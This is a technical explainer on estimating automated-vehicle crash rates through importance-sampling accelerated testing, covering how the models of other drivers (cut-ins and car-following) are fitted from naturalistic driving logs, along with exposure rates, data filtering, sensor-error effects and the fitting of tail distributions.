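# Fitting models of other drivers from driving logs to estimate automated-vehicle crash rates by accelerated testing

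## Estimating a crash rate against a model of other drivers

Accelerated testing estimates, mostly in simulation, how often an automated vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. Engineers fit a probability model to naturalistic driving data, which records how people normally drive. They then alter the model so that the simulated drivers around the vehicle cut in closely or brake hard far more often than real drivers do, count the crashes, and scale the result back down with probability weights. A group at the University of Michigan applied this idea to automated vehicles in the mid-2010s. It is based on importance sampling, which estimates a probability under one distribution from samples drawn from another. Analysts were already using importance sampling for rare events in finance, insurance and telecommunication networks.

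An accelerated test estimates the crash rate in traffic that follows a model of normal driving, called the nominal model. The estimate applies to real roads only as far as the nominal model matches real traffic.

### Why road mileage falls short

The obvious alternative to modelling other drivers is to put the vehicle on the road and count its crashes. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used US figures for 2013 to estimate how much driving that would take. Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles that year and had 5.7 million police-reported crashes, of which 30,057 were fatal. That is one police-reported crash per 0.53 million miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. A driver covering the average 14,012 miles a year would have a police-reported crash once every 38 years on average.

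The rates have changed little since. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes and 36,297 fatal ones over 3,294 billion miles, or one police-reported crash per 0.53 million miles and one fatal crash per 91 million miles. Both figures count crashes, and a crash usually involves more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council (NSC) puts the number of vehicles in those 2024 crashes at 10.9 million, or about 0.30 million miles per crash-involved vehicle. A test vehicle's record includes every crash it is involved in, so miles per crash-involved vehicle is the fairer human benchmark.

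Estimating a crash rate also takes far more driving than observing one crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, according to an engineering.com article, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Estimating the rate to within 20% at the same confidence would take 8.8 billion miles, GlobalSpec reported.

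Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the company reconstructs the human benchmark, but also that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, working separately on 50 million of the miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Road mileage can therefore settle some questions about crashes as common as those with injuries, for an operator already running thousands of cars. Waymo still lacks the miles to assess fatal crashes separately, since human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the national rate.

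Mileage also doesn't help much before release. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, add that developers update their software while the miles accumulate, so the newest version has always driven far fewer miles than the total.

### The crash probability and the cost of plain simulation

Simulation removes the cost of the road but needs a precise statement of what to estimate. Take a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane ahead of the automated vehicle. That other car is the principal other vehicle, the one whose behavior the tester will later make more dangerous. In the lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues describe each cut-in by three numbers at the moment the car crosses the lane marking: its speed, the gap to the vehicle behind, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). Call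 these numbers together x, and let f(x) be their probability density under the nominal model. Let I(x) equal 1 if the vehicle under test crashes when it meets cut-in x, and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is then the expected value of I under the nominal model:

γ = E_f[I(x)] = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

I(x) depends on the vehicle under test, and the tester finds it by running the simulation, while f(x) depends on other drivers and has to come from data. The same definition covers whole traffic scenes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, let x include the starting positions of all vehicles and every action the surrounding vehicles take at each step. They also replace the 0 or 1 value of I(x) with the probability of a crash given x, since a vehicle run by neural networks may respond differently to the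 same x.

The rate of cut-in crashes per mile is the crash probability per cut-in multiplied by exposure, the number of cut-ins per mile. Zhao and colleagues counted one cut-in with a closing gap per 7.64 miles of recorded driving, so a crash probability of γ per cut-in gives γ/7.64 cut-in crashes per mile.

Plain simulation, often called crude Monte Carlo, draws n cut-ins from f, runs each one, and takes the share that end in a crash. Each run is a coin toss with probability γ, so the variance of that share is γ(1 − γ)/n. The half-width of a confidence interval is z standard deviations, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the half-width is to be no more than a fraction β of γ itself, then

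z √[(1 − γ)/(γn)] ≤ β, which gives n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ

For 95% confidence and β = 0.2, the first factor is about 96. When γ is small, the second factor is close to 1/γ, so the test must run until about 96 crashes have happened. The RAND study's 8.8 billion miles is likewise the distance at which 96 deaths would be expected at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Simulation lowers the cost of each mile but does not change the number of miles required.

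### Sampling danger and weighting it back

Importance sampling attacks the number itself. Choose a second density q(x), the accelerated distribution, under which dangerous cut-ins are common. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral changes nothing:

γ = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[I(x) w(x)], where w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is called the weight, or likelihood ratio. The tester draws cut-ins from q, adds up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divides by the total number of runs. A crash in a cut-in that q makes a thousand times more frequent therefore counts as a thousandth of a crash. The density q must be positive for every cut-in that has positive density under f and would cause a crash, or the estimate will miss that crash.

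The sample size now depends on how much the weights vary:

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E_q[I(x) w(x)²]/γ² − 1)

When q equals f, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for plain simulation. A well-chosen q brings the ratio closer to 1 and sharply cuts the number of runs needed. A badly chosen q can require more runs than plain simulation, so researchers have studied separately how to find a good one.

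Huang and colleagues set the whole procedure out in four steps:

1. Model the behavior of the principal other vehicle as f(x), using large-scale naturalistic driving data.
2. Skew f(x) into an accelerated distribution that makes intense encounters more frequent.
3. Run the tests under the accelerated distribution.
4. Use importance sampling to skew the results back to everyday driving.

Recorded traffic enters at the first step only. Everything after it is computation on f.

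In the lane-change study, with a looser target of 80% confidence and plus or minus 20%, Zhao and colleagues estimated a simulated vehicle's crash rate from 4,020 miles of accelerated driving, compared with 47.1 million miles without acceleration. Part of this reduction comes from skipping the uneventful road between cut-ins, which any simulation that starts at the cut-in would also skip. For conflicts, which they define as cases where the vehicle comes too near the car that cut in, the distance fell by a factor of 2,770, while the number of simulated cut-ins fell from 5,900 to 364. Importance sampling therefore accounts for a factor of 16, and skipping road accounts for the rest. The share from importance sampling grows as the event gets rarer.

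### A worked cut-in

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the method. It describes a cut-in by its inverse time to collision, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, in units of 1/s. Larger values are more dangerous. Under the nominal model, this value follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1 per second, so a typical cut-in leaves around ten seconds to collision. Zhao and colleagues also used an exponential distribution for this variable. In the example, the vehicle under test crashes whenever the value exceeds 1 per second, which means that less than one second remains.

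The probability that an exponential variable with mean 0.1 exceeds 1 is e^-10, or about 4.5 in 100,000. Estimating this probability to within 20% at 95% confidence by plain simulation takes 96 × (e^10 − 1), or about 2.1 million, runs, and in nearly all of them the car would merge uneventfully.

If we instead draw x from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the weight is the nominal density 10e^(−10x) divided by the accelerated density e^(−x), which is 10e^(−9x). More than a third of runs then end in a crash. A crash has a weight of about 0.0012 if the cut-in is right at the threshold, and less if it is more violent, because the nominal density falls faster than the accelerated one. For the sample size, the expected value of I(x)w(x)² is the integral of 100e^(−19x) from 1 upwards, which is (100/19)e^(−19). Dividing by γ² = e^(−20) gives about 14.3, subtracting 1 leaves 13.3, and multiplying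 by 96 gives roughly 1,280 runs.

| | Plain simulation | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inverse time to collision in the tests | 0.1 per second | 1 per second |
| Runs that end in a crash | 4.5 in 100,000 | 37 in 100 |
| Average weight of a crash | 1 | 0.00012 |
| Runs for a 95% interval of ±20% | about 2.1 million | about 1,280 |
| Crashes among those runs | about 96 | about 470 |

The last row shows that accelerated testing requires more crashes than unaccelerated testing, because crashes with unequal weights each provide less information. But it produces crashes about 8,000 times as often.

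### Unbiased relative to what

The identity behind the weights is exact. However strongly q exaggerates the danger, the weighted average settles on ∫ I(x) f(x) dx, the crash probability under the nominal model. Let p(x) be the density of what real drivers do. The quantity of interest is ∫ I(x) p(x) dx, and the gap between the two is

∫ I(x) [f(x) − p(x)] dx

This expression contains neither the accelerated distribution nor the number of runs. The weights fully correct for the skewing but do not correct for errors in the nominal model.

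In the cut-in example, suppose the true mean is 0.11 per second instead of 0.1. The real crash probability is then e^(−1/0.11), about 11 in 100,000, which is two and a half times the estimate. The 1,280 accelerated runs would still give an interval of roughly 3.6 to 5.4 in 100,000. Ten times as many runs or a better accelerated distribution would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

If a maneuver has zero density under f, its weight is also zero, so a crash it caused would add nothing to the estimate even if the tester put it into the simulation. Zhao and colleagues assume that the car cutting in holds its speed during the lane change. Their crash rate therefore excludes crashes in which a driver cuts in and then brakes, however the vehicle under test would have responded.

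An estimate called "unbiased" in this literature may therefore be unbiased only relative to the fitted model f. Zhao and colleagues call their accelerated lane-change test unbiased because its conflict rate converges to the rate from non-accelerated simulation, but that simulation draws from the same fitted model. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports crash rates that converge to those of "naturalistic driving tests", which were also simulations, 430 million of them against 3,840 accelerated ones. Comparing the rates would expose a mistake in the weights or an accelerated distribution that misses some of the crashes, but it cannot expose a mistake in f, because both rates are computed from f.

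Liu and colleagues also use "unbiased" in a stronger sense. They write that an unbiased estimate of a crash rate requires a naturalistic driving environment (a simulation in which every surrounding vehicle follows the nominal model) whose driver behavior and frequency of safety-critical events both match the recorded data. Weights cannot make the simulation match real driving. In the same paper, they say that their weights ensure unbiased results, which is true only in the first sense, and they acknowledge that crash frequencies in such an environment may not match real-world statistics even where ordinary driving does.

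Huang and colleagues warn that when one simple distribution is fitted to all cut-ins, normal driving dominates and the fit may have large errors in the tail, the rare extreme cases where crashes occur. Zhao and colleagues had 173,692 cut-ins with a closing gap to fit. If the exponential with mean 0.1 were exactly right, about eight of them would lie above the crash threshold of the worked example, and the other 173,684 would determine the fitted mean.

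## Turning driving logs into maneuvers, states and exposure rates

Zhao and colleagues fitted a density to 173,692 cut-ins from continuous sensor recordings of cars driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They first had to decide what counts as a cut-in, at what instant to measure it, and which cut-ins to leave out. These decisions affect both the crash probability per cut-in and the number of cut-ins per mile, which are multiplied to give the crash rate.

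### What the data sets cover

The recordings come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which put connected vehicles (cars that exchange messages by radio) into everyday traffic. By April 2015 its 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles. Only 98 of them, all sedans, carried the recording system and camera that measure lane markings and the distance to other vehicles. Zhao and colleagues computed the frequency of cut-ins over 1,325,964 miles, less than 4% of the total. Nationally, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash once every 0.30 million miles on average, so cars covering 1.3 million miles would have about four such crashes of all types, far too few to estimate how often human drivers crash after a cut-in.

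The University of Michigan also holds data from the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System project (IVBSS), in which 108 randomly sampled drivers drove 16 instrumented Honda Accords for more than 40 days.

For crashes recorded from inside the car, researchers use two other US studies. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study was the first large-scale study of its kind, according to Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *VTTIData*, and it recorded lane changes that led to rear-end crashes and near-crashes. SHRP2, a later and larger study, also recorded crashes and near-crashes. Purushothaman and Manjunath, in *Analysis and modelling of drivers’ responses to safety-critical lane changes*, used it to study dangerous lane changes by heavy vehicles. Dangerous events are scarce even in these two studies, and Zhao and colleagues note that most earlier lane-change studies had only hundreds of lane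 changes.

An instrumented car records traffic only from its own position. The highD data set avoids this limit by using drone recordings of German highways. A drone captures every vehicle on a stretch of road, including those that a truck would hide from a car behind it, but only for the seconds each vehicle takes to drive through. HighD is therefore a good source for gaps and speeds in ordinary traffic but a poor one for rare events.

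Roadside sensors can stay in place until crashes happen. For *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues used data from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. The team mounted its sensors on light poles in late 2021, according to Ann Arbor Observer's *Virtual Roundabout*. The system records each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The data include the trajectories of vehicles that crashed, along with videos and police reports. Yan and colleagues write that most public data sets lack crashes. They used a second data set, from a roundabout near Aachen in Germany, only to check normal driving, so the crash data describe one unusually dangerous junction.

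The newest source of driving logs is the fleets of sensor-equipped cars run by self-driving developers. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from the Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting Dataset. For a separate traffic simulation, they took car-following parameters that other researchers had calibrated to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the 100-Car study. The Argoverse and Waymo datasets consist of short clips, made for research on predicting how road users move. Without continuous mileage to divide by, a count of cut-ins in these clips can't give their frequency, though the clips can show how cut-ins vary. Liu and colleagues used the cut-ins to choose test cases of graded difficulty, and they set the crash frequency in their traffic simulation from Michigan crash records.

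### Extracting a cut-in

Zhao and colleagues reduced the Safety Pilot recordings to cut-ins as follows:

1. Use the camera to track the lane markings and the range, which is the distance from the front edge of the recording car to the rear edge of the other vehicle.
2. Register a lane change at the instant when the center line of the other vehicle crosses the lane marking.
3. Keep the event if both vehicles are moving at between 2 and 40 m/s and the range is between 0.1 and 75 m.
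4. Use it in the cut-in model only if the range is shrinking.

The third step left 403,581 lane changes, and the fourth left 173,692, or 43% of them.

Suppose the recording car is traveling at 30 m/s and another car crosses the lane marking 15 m ahead at 27 m/s. The closing speed is 3 m/s and the time to collision is 5 seconds, so the inverse time to collision is 0.2 per second. If the rule instead used the moment the car began to drift over, one second earlier, the gap would be 18 m and the inverse time to collision 0.17 per second, so the same maneuver would look a sixth less dangerous in the data.

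In the other 229,889 lane changes, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the car behind, so the gap was steady or growing. The model holds the speed of the car cutting in constant, so none of these lane changes can lead to a crash in the simulation.

The limits in the third step also exclude some dangerous events. The lower speed limit removes lane changes in nearly stationary queues. The lower range limit removes lane changes by cars that are still alongside, which is how a sideswipe starts. The upper range limit mostly removes cut-ins too distant to matter.

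### Two extractions from the same program

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reused the Safety Pilot data to simulate highway traffic. They pooled it with IVBSS and ended up with far fewer lane changes.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Safety Pilot | Safety Pilot and IVBSS |
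| Roads | Highways and local roads | Highways |
| Speed | 2 to 40 m/s | 20 to 40 m/s |
| Conditions | No restriction stated | Dry surface, daylight |
| Lane changes | 403,581 | About 14,000 |
| Use | Density of cut-ins at the lane crossing | Table of driver actions for each traffic state |

The counts differ by a factor of 29, even though the smaller one draws on an additional project. Part of the difference comes from the amount of driving that passed the filters. Feng and colleagues had 186 million data points, recorded at ten per second. If each point is one reading from one car, they cover about 5,200 hours, or between 230,000 and 460,000 miles at the permitted speeds. That is one lane change per 17 to 33 miles, compared with one per 3.3 miles for Zhao and colleagues.

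The filters may not explain all of that remaining gap. Zhao and colleagues counted other vehicles moving into the lane ahead of the recording car. Feng and colleagues identified lane changes from the lateral distance to the lane markings, and some or all of these may be lane changes by the recording car itself. Drivers change lanes and experience cut-ins at different rates, so the two counts should not be used as estimates of the same frequency.

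Filters like these are legitimate if the test has the same limits. *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Testing Scenario Design and Implementation* (Feng, Bao and Liu, 2023) lists road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions as the minimum that a vehicle's operating domain must specify. A crash rate from the highway data is a rate per mile of dry, daytime highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s. To extend it to all highway driving, the tester would need the crash rate under each excluded condition, weighted by that condition's share of the miles. If 30% of the miles were wet or dark and the crash rate on them were twice as high (both figures are invented), the overall rate would be 1.3 times the rate from the filtered data.

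Less obviously, the speed filter cuts off the later part of a stop. A driver who meets the end of a traffic jam and brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² drops out of the data after 2.5 seconds, on reaching 20 m/s. Highway queues are a common setting for hard braking, and a model fitted to the filtered data includes only the first part of that braking.

### From crashes per cut-in to crashes per mile

Let N be the number of events that remain after filtering, M the miles over which the cars recorded them, and γ the crash probability fitted to those N events. Then

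crashes per mile = (N/M) × γ

N and γ must refer to the same events. Zhao and colleagues' rate of one cut-in per 7.64 miles counts only the 173,692 lane changes with a closing gap, the same events their γ refers to. Combining that γ with the exposure from all 403,581 lane changes, one per 3.3 miles, would make the crash rate 2.3 times too high.

In their simulation, that mistake would raise the estimated crash rate from one per 1.15 million miles to one per 0.49 million miles. The 47.1 million miles they needed without acceleration correspond to about 41 crashes at their target precision, which implies the first rate, or roughly 6.7 crashes per million closing-gap cut-ins. The second rate comes from using the frequency of all lane changes instead. Comparing accelerated with unaccelerated tests would not reveal the error if both used the same exposure. The 403,581 events could serve as N only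 if γ were first multiplied by 0.43, because 57% of lane changes cannot cause a crash in the model.

If a tester estimates γ by counting, the number of harmless events the filters let through does not affect the estimated crash rate, because adding them raises N and lowers γ in the same proportion. But when γ comes from a fitted density, moving a limit that affects only safe events can change the result considerably. Take the exponential with mean 0.1 per second from the worked example, where a crash happens above 1 per second. Suppose a wider range limit adds 10% more cut-ins, all with an inverse time to collision close to zero. The fitted mean falls to 0.091, and the probability of exceeding the threshold falls from e^(−10) to e^(−11). After allowing for the 10% rise in exposure, the estimated crash rate is 60% lower, although the dangerous cut-ins in the data are the same.

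Simulations of whole traffic need exposure per time step instead of per mile. Feng and colleagues simulate in one-second steps, but their data come in steps of a tenth of a second. Under the interpretation of their data points used above, 14,000 lane changes in 5,200 hours is one per 1,330 seconds, or one per 13,300 data points. Using 1 in 13,300 as the probability for each one-second step would make lane changes ten times too rare in the simulation.

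The exposure figure also depends on who was driving the recording car. The drivers of 98 sedans experienced one cut-in per 7.64 miles at the following distances they kept. Liu and colleagues note that an automated vehicle can reduce the number of cut-ins it faces, for instance by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. A vehicle that leaves longer gaps may attract more cut-ins, though ones that are easier to handle. A simulation that starts at the cut-in and multiplies by a fixed frequency cannot account for these effects. In a simulation of continuous traffic, the number of cut-ins can change with how the vehicle drives.

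### Missing drivers and conditions

The Safety Pilot vehicles drove in and around one Michigan city. The drivers who cut in front of them were not study participants, which helps because they include whoever was on the road nearby. But they represent only the traffic on the routes and at the hours that the 98 sedans drove, and people drive differently in other places. The *Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study*, a project by Tongji University, General Motors and Virginia Tech, collected comparable recordings in China from December 2012 to December 2015, with 60 drivers and five cars covering 161,055 km. That is about 100,000 miles, a thirteenth of the distance used to estimate the Michigan cut-in rate. If cut-ins were as frequent in Shanghai as in Ann Arbor, the cars would have met about 13,000 of them, with an expected 0.6 or so above the crash threshold of the worked example.

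Traffic has also changed since these projects collected their data. Driver assistance now controls following distance and braking in many cars. In a 2024 report for the Federal Highway Administration, Ma, Xia and James describe a lack of detailed naturalistic data that include vehicles with driver assistance or automation.

The highway data deliberately exclude night and rain. Other gaps come from sensor limitations, since a lane-crossing rule needs visible lane markings. *Evaluating the Quality of Lane Change Event* reports that, on Dutch field-test data, an algorithm detected lane changes effectively on motorways by day and night and in dry and wet conditions, but significantly worse on trunk roads, where the sensor signals were poorer. Missed events directly lower N. If an extraction misses more of them on one type of road, the fitted density is also skewed toward the other types.

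A camera inside a car cannot record vehicles hidden behind others. When a driver cuts in because a car two places ahead has stopped, the log may show the cut-in without its cause, and a model fitted to the log will treat the maneuver as random. A vehicle that emerges from behind a truck may appear in the log only after it has begun to change lanes.

### How sensor error changes the extremes

Zhao and colleagues put the error of the range measurement at about 5% at 45 m and 10% at 90 m. If the percentage grows in proportion to distance, as these figures suggest, the error is about 8% at the 75 m limit and about 1%, or a tenth of a meter, at 10 m. The cut-ins that matter most are often close, where the measurement is more accurate, but a fast car approaching a slow one can be in danger at long range too.

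They do not estimate how this error affects the crash rate, or say whether it is random or systematic. The distinction matters because a systematic error shifts the fitted mean. In the worked example, if every range reads 5% too short, every inverse time to collision comes out about 5% too high, the fitted mean rises from 0.1 to 0.105 per second, and the probability of exceeding 1 per second rises by 65%. If every range reads 5% too long, that probability falls by 39%.

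Random errors mostly cancel in the mean. With independent 5% errors, the fitted mean rises by 0.25% and the estimated crash probability by about 2.5%. But the number of measured values above the threshold rises by 13%. Many more cut-ins lie just below the threshold than just above it, so errors move more of them above it than below it. With 10% errors, the number rises by 65%. Random error therefore affects a tail fitted directly to the extreme observations more than a single exponential fitted to all the data.

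Closing speed is harder to measure than range because it is a rate of change. If two readings taken one second apart at 45 m had independent errors of 5%, or 2.25 m, the closing speed would be off by about 3 m/s, as much as the closing speed itself in the cut-in described earlier. Successive camera readings tend to err in the same direction, so the actual error should be smaller. Any remaining error will also make some growing gaps look like shrinking ones, and the reverse, and so affect which lane changes enter the model.

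Computing acceleration requires differencing positions twice, which amplifies noise further. With an independent error of 0.1 m in each position and ten readings per second, the computed acceleration has a standard error of about 24 m/s², more than twice the 10 m/s² that Zhao and colleagues assume for emergency braking on a high-friction road. The raw values are useless, so analysts smooth them.

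Smoothing has the opposite effect on the extremes. If deceleration during a brake application climbs to 8 m/s² and returns to zero within one second, the peak is 6 m/s² when averaged over half a second and 4 m/s² when averaged over a full second. Slow sampling has a similar effect. With positions taken 2.5 times a second, as at the Ann Arbor roundabout, double differencing gives at most 5.9 m/s² for the same brake application, and the same 0.1 m position error adds noise of about 1.5 m/s². The measured rate of braking harder than 6 m/s² thus depends partly on the filter, and two groups could get different rates from the same recording without either making a mistake.

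## Probability densities for a single cut-in or car-following event

The Michigan recordings yield 173,692 closing-gap cut-ins, each with a speed, a range and a time to collision at the lane crossing. Importance sampling needs a density f(x) rather than a list of events, because computing the weights requires the probability of cut-ins that no car recorded. The 2016 lane-change study built this density from three one-variable distributions. Later studies changed the shape of those distributions or stopped treating the variables as independent.

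### The 2016 lane-change model

Zhao and colleagues use the reciprocals of range and time to collision, 1/R and 1/TTC, so that dangerous cut-ins lie in the upper tail of both. They generate each simulated cut-in in four steps:

1. Draw the speed v_L of the car cutting in from the histogram of recorded speeds, which has one peak for local roads and one for highways.
2. Draw 1/R from a Pareto distribution, f(x) = (1/σ)[1 + k(x − θ)/σ]^(−1−1/k), where k sets the shape, σ the scale and θ the lower threshold.
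3. Draw 1/TTC from an exponential distribution, f(x) = (1/λ)e^(−x/λ), whose mean λ falls as v_L rises.
4. Divide the range by the time to collision to get the closing speed, and add it to v_L to get the speed of the automated vehicle.

For example, suppose v_L is 25 m/s, 1/R is 0.05 per meter and 1/TTC is 0.15 per second. The range is then 20 m and the closing speed 3 m/s, so the automated vehicle starts at 28 m/s.

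They chose the Pareto distribution from 17 families by the Bayesian Information Criterion, BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L, where p is the number of parameters, N the number of observations and L the likelihood, and lower values are better. For 1/TTC, the BICs of the exponential and the Pareto were within 0.23% of each other, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. However, families should be compared by the absolute difference in BIC rather than the percentage. For 173,692 values from an exponential with mean 0.1 per second, as in the worked cut-in example, the BIC is about −452,000, so a gap of 0.23% is about 1,000 points. Statisticians usually treat a difference of ten as strong evidence for one family over another.

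### What the assumptions exclude

Zhao and colleagues plotted time to collision (TTC) for several range intervals, saw little difference, and treated TTC and range as independent at a given v_L. They cannot be exactly independent, because the data include only events in which both vehicles moved at less than 40 m/s. A driver approaching a car that is moving at 20 m/s can therefore close at no more than 20 m/s, so 1/TTC can reach 2 per second at a range of 10 m but can't exceed 0.27 at 75 m. An exponential distribution with mean 0.1, applied at every range, would put 7% of draws at 75 m above that limit.

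Combinations of range R and time to collision (TTC) that imply an impossible closing speed are especially dangerous. To avoid hitting a car that holds its speed, the vehicle behind must brake at R/(2 TTC²) or harder. With one second to collision, that is 5 m/s² from 10 m and 20 m/s² from 40 m. Unless the simulation discards draws with an impossible closing speed, the estimate will include crashes from situations that no recorded driver could have come close to.

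Zhao and colleagues fit the mean λ separately in each speed interval, place each fitted value at the center of its interval, interpolate linearly between the centers, and extrapolate beyond the outermost ones. Extrapolation raises λ at low speeds, so slow traffic contributes far more than its share of crashes. For example, if a tenth of cut-ins had a mean of 0.15 per second and the rest had a mean of 0.1, with the same crash threshold of 1 per second, that tenth would cause about three quarters of the crashes.

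Of the three stages of a lane change (the decision, the acceptance of a gap and the execution), the model covers only gap acceptance. The other car holds its speed and doesn't respond to the vehicle behind. It never brakes after cutting in, which removes some crashes from the estimate, and it never speeds up to open the gap or swerves back, which adds some. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

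Truncating the range at 75 m excludes few crashes on a dry road. The largest closing speed the filters allow is 38 m/s, and braking to remove it within 75 m takes 9.6 m/s², just under the 10 m/s² assumed for emergency braking. On a wet road, where a car may brake only half as hard, some cut-ins from beyond 75 m would also end in a crash.

### Conflicts, crashes and injuries

The vehicle under test combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the car ahead, with automatic emergency braking. Zhao and colleagues modeled the emergency braking on a 2011 Volvo V60. The braking triggers when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed, and the deceleration then builds up at a limited rate. They caution that this model is an approximation and may not represent production systems well.

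The paper plots the three event rates without stating them, but two can be calculated from the number of unaccelerated runs. Those runs stopped after about 41 events, so the 5,900 runs for conflicts give a rate of one conflict per 145 closing-gap cut-ins, or one per 1,100 miles. The same calculation gives the crash rate already derived, 6.7 per million cut-ins, or one per 1.15 million miles.

A conflict occurs when the automated vehicle enters a zone that reaches 30 feet behind the other car. A closing-gap cut-in that starts within 30 feet is therefore a conflict before the automated vehicle can react. This makes the conflict rate depend heavily on the Pareto fit for 1/R, so it is a weak measure of the controller. Crashes depend mainly on the exponential fit for 1/TTC. Consistent with this, the search for accelerated distributions shifted almost only 1/R for conflicts and almost only 1/TTC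 for crashes.

The injury estimate counts each crash as its probability of moderate-to-fatal injury, 1/(1 + e^(6.69 − 0.1Δv)), where Δv is the closing speed at impact. The coefficients depend on the unit of speed. For an impact at 10 m/s, the formula gives 0.3% with Δv in m/s and 4.4% with Δv in km/h. The injury rate can't be inferred from the number of runs needed, which is nearly the same whether the average crash has a high or a low probability of injury.

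### A random process for the car ahead

A simulated cut-in needs random draws only at the start. When one car follows another, the lead car can change speed at any moment, so Zhao and colleagues, in the car-following study, draw its acceleration anew at every step of 0.3 seconds:

a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁a(k) + h₂v(k) + u, where u is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The fitted values are h₀ = 0.034, h₁ = 0.852, h₂ = −0.0014 and σ = 0.395 m/s². With these values, the lead car keeps 85% of its current acceleration, its speed drifts weakly toward 24 m/s, and it receives a random change in acceleration. The values come from 163,332 car-following episodes in 1.3 million miles of Safety Pilot driving. Each episode lasted more than 50 seconds at a range of 0.1 to 90 m, with no lane change by either car and no other vehicle cutting in between them.

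Two steps in the fitting understate hard braking. First, the fitting procedure differentiates the lead car's speed to get its acceleration and smooths the result with a moving average of 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds. This smoothing would reduce the peak in the earlier example of a one-second brake application from 8 m/s² to 2.5 m/s². Second, the procedure uses a robust regression that gives outliers less weight, and in this data the outliers include the hardest braking.

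Zhao and colleagues also set physical limits on the search for dangerous maneuvers. They keep acceleration within ±9.81 m/s², speed between 1 and 50 m/s, and the random term within ±1.2 m/s², about three standard deviations. But the normal distribution restricts acceleration more tightly than these limits do. Ignoring the weak speed term, the long-run standard deviation of the acceleration is σ/√(1 − h₁²), or 0.75 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² is then 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, which the model produces in about one step per 1,500 hours of following. Braking at 6 m/s² would occur about once in ten million years. Real drivers brake that hard for queues and red lights, but the model leaves out such causes because the lead car's next acceleration depends only on its current speed and acceleration.

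The controller under test adjusts its force based on how far the gap is from a two-second headway and how fast the gap is changing. It has no separate emergency brake. Both cars start at 20 m/s. In a typical crash in the accelerated tests, the lead car speeds up, the automated vehicle speeds up to catch it and overshoots, and the lead car then brakes hard. Overshoot is a weakness of this controller, and a production car with emergency braking might avoid many of these crashes.

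The paper plots the car-following rates, which can also be calculated from the run counts. The 430 million unaccelerated runs correspond to about one crash per 10 million simulated following episodes, and the 1.07 million runs for conflicts (a gap below 30 feet) correspond to one conflict per 26,000 episodes. These rates can't be added to the cut-in rates until both are in the same unit. Converting the car-following rates requires the number of comparable episodes per mile.

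### Fitting the tail separately

To keep ordinary driving from determining the tail, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, replaced the single families with a piecewise mixture, and Huang and colleagues extended it in their 2017 paper on piecewise models. They cut the axis at chosen points γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and fit each piece only to the data that fall within it:

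f(x) = Σ πᵢ fᵢ(x | γᵢ₋₁ ≤ x < γᵢ)

The weight πᵢ is the share of observations in piece i. Each fᵢ is a standard distribution restricted to its piece and rescaled to integrate to one. For example, a bounded exponential with rate θ has the density θe^(−θx)/(e^(−θγ₁) − e^(−θγ₂)) between γ₁ and γ₂.

The full model uses three bounded exponentials for 1/R. For 1/TTC it uses a mixture of two normal distributions centered on zero for the body and an exponential for the tail. The expectation-maximization algorithm fits the mixture by alternating between estimating the probability that each observation belongs to each normal and refitting the normals with those probabilities as weights. The model has a separate 1/TTC fit for each of three speed bands, instead of a mean interpolated across speeds. Together the bands span 5 to 35 m/s, which leaves out both ends of the recorded range. The full model has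 18 parameters, compared with 4 for the single distributions.

When the tail is fitted separately, harmless cut-ins no longer change the estimated crash rate as they did with the single exponential. Adding more of them lowers the tail's share of the data and raises the number of cut-ins per mile by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

The disadvantage is that fewer observations determine the tail. Suppose the exponential with mean 0.1 per second is exactly right and a crash still needs 1/TTC above 1 per second. The sampling error then depends strongly on how much of the data the fit uses:

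| Method | Cut-ins that set the tail | Standard error of the crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential for all cut-ins | 173,692 | 2.4% |
| Separate exponential above 0.5 per second | about 1,170 | 15% |
| Direct count above 1 per second | about 8 | 36% |

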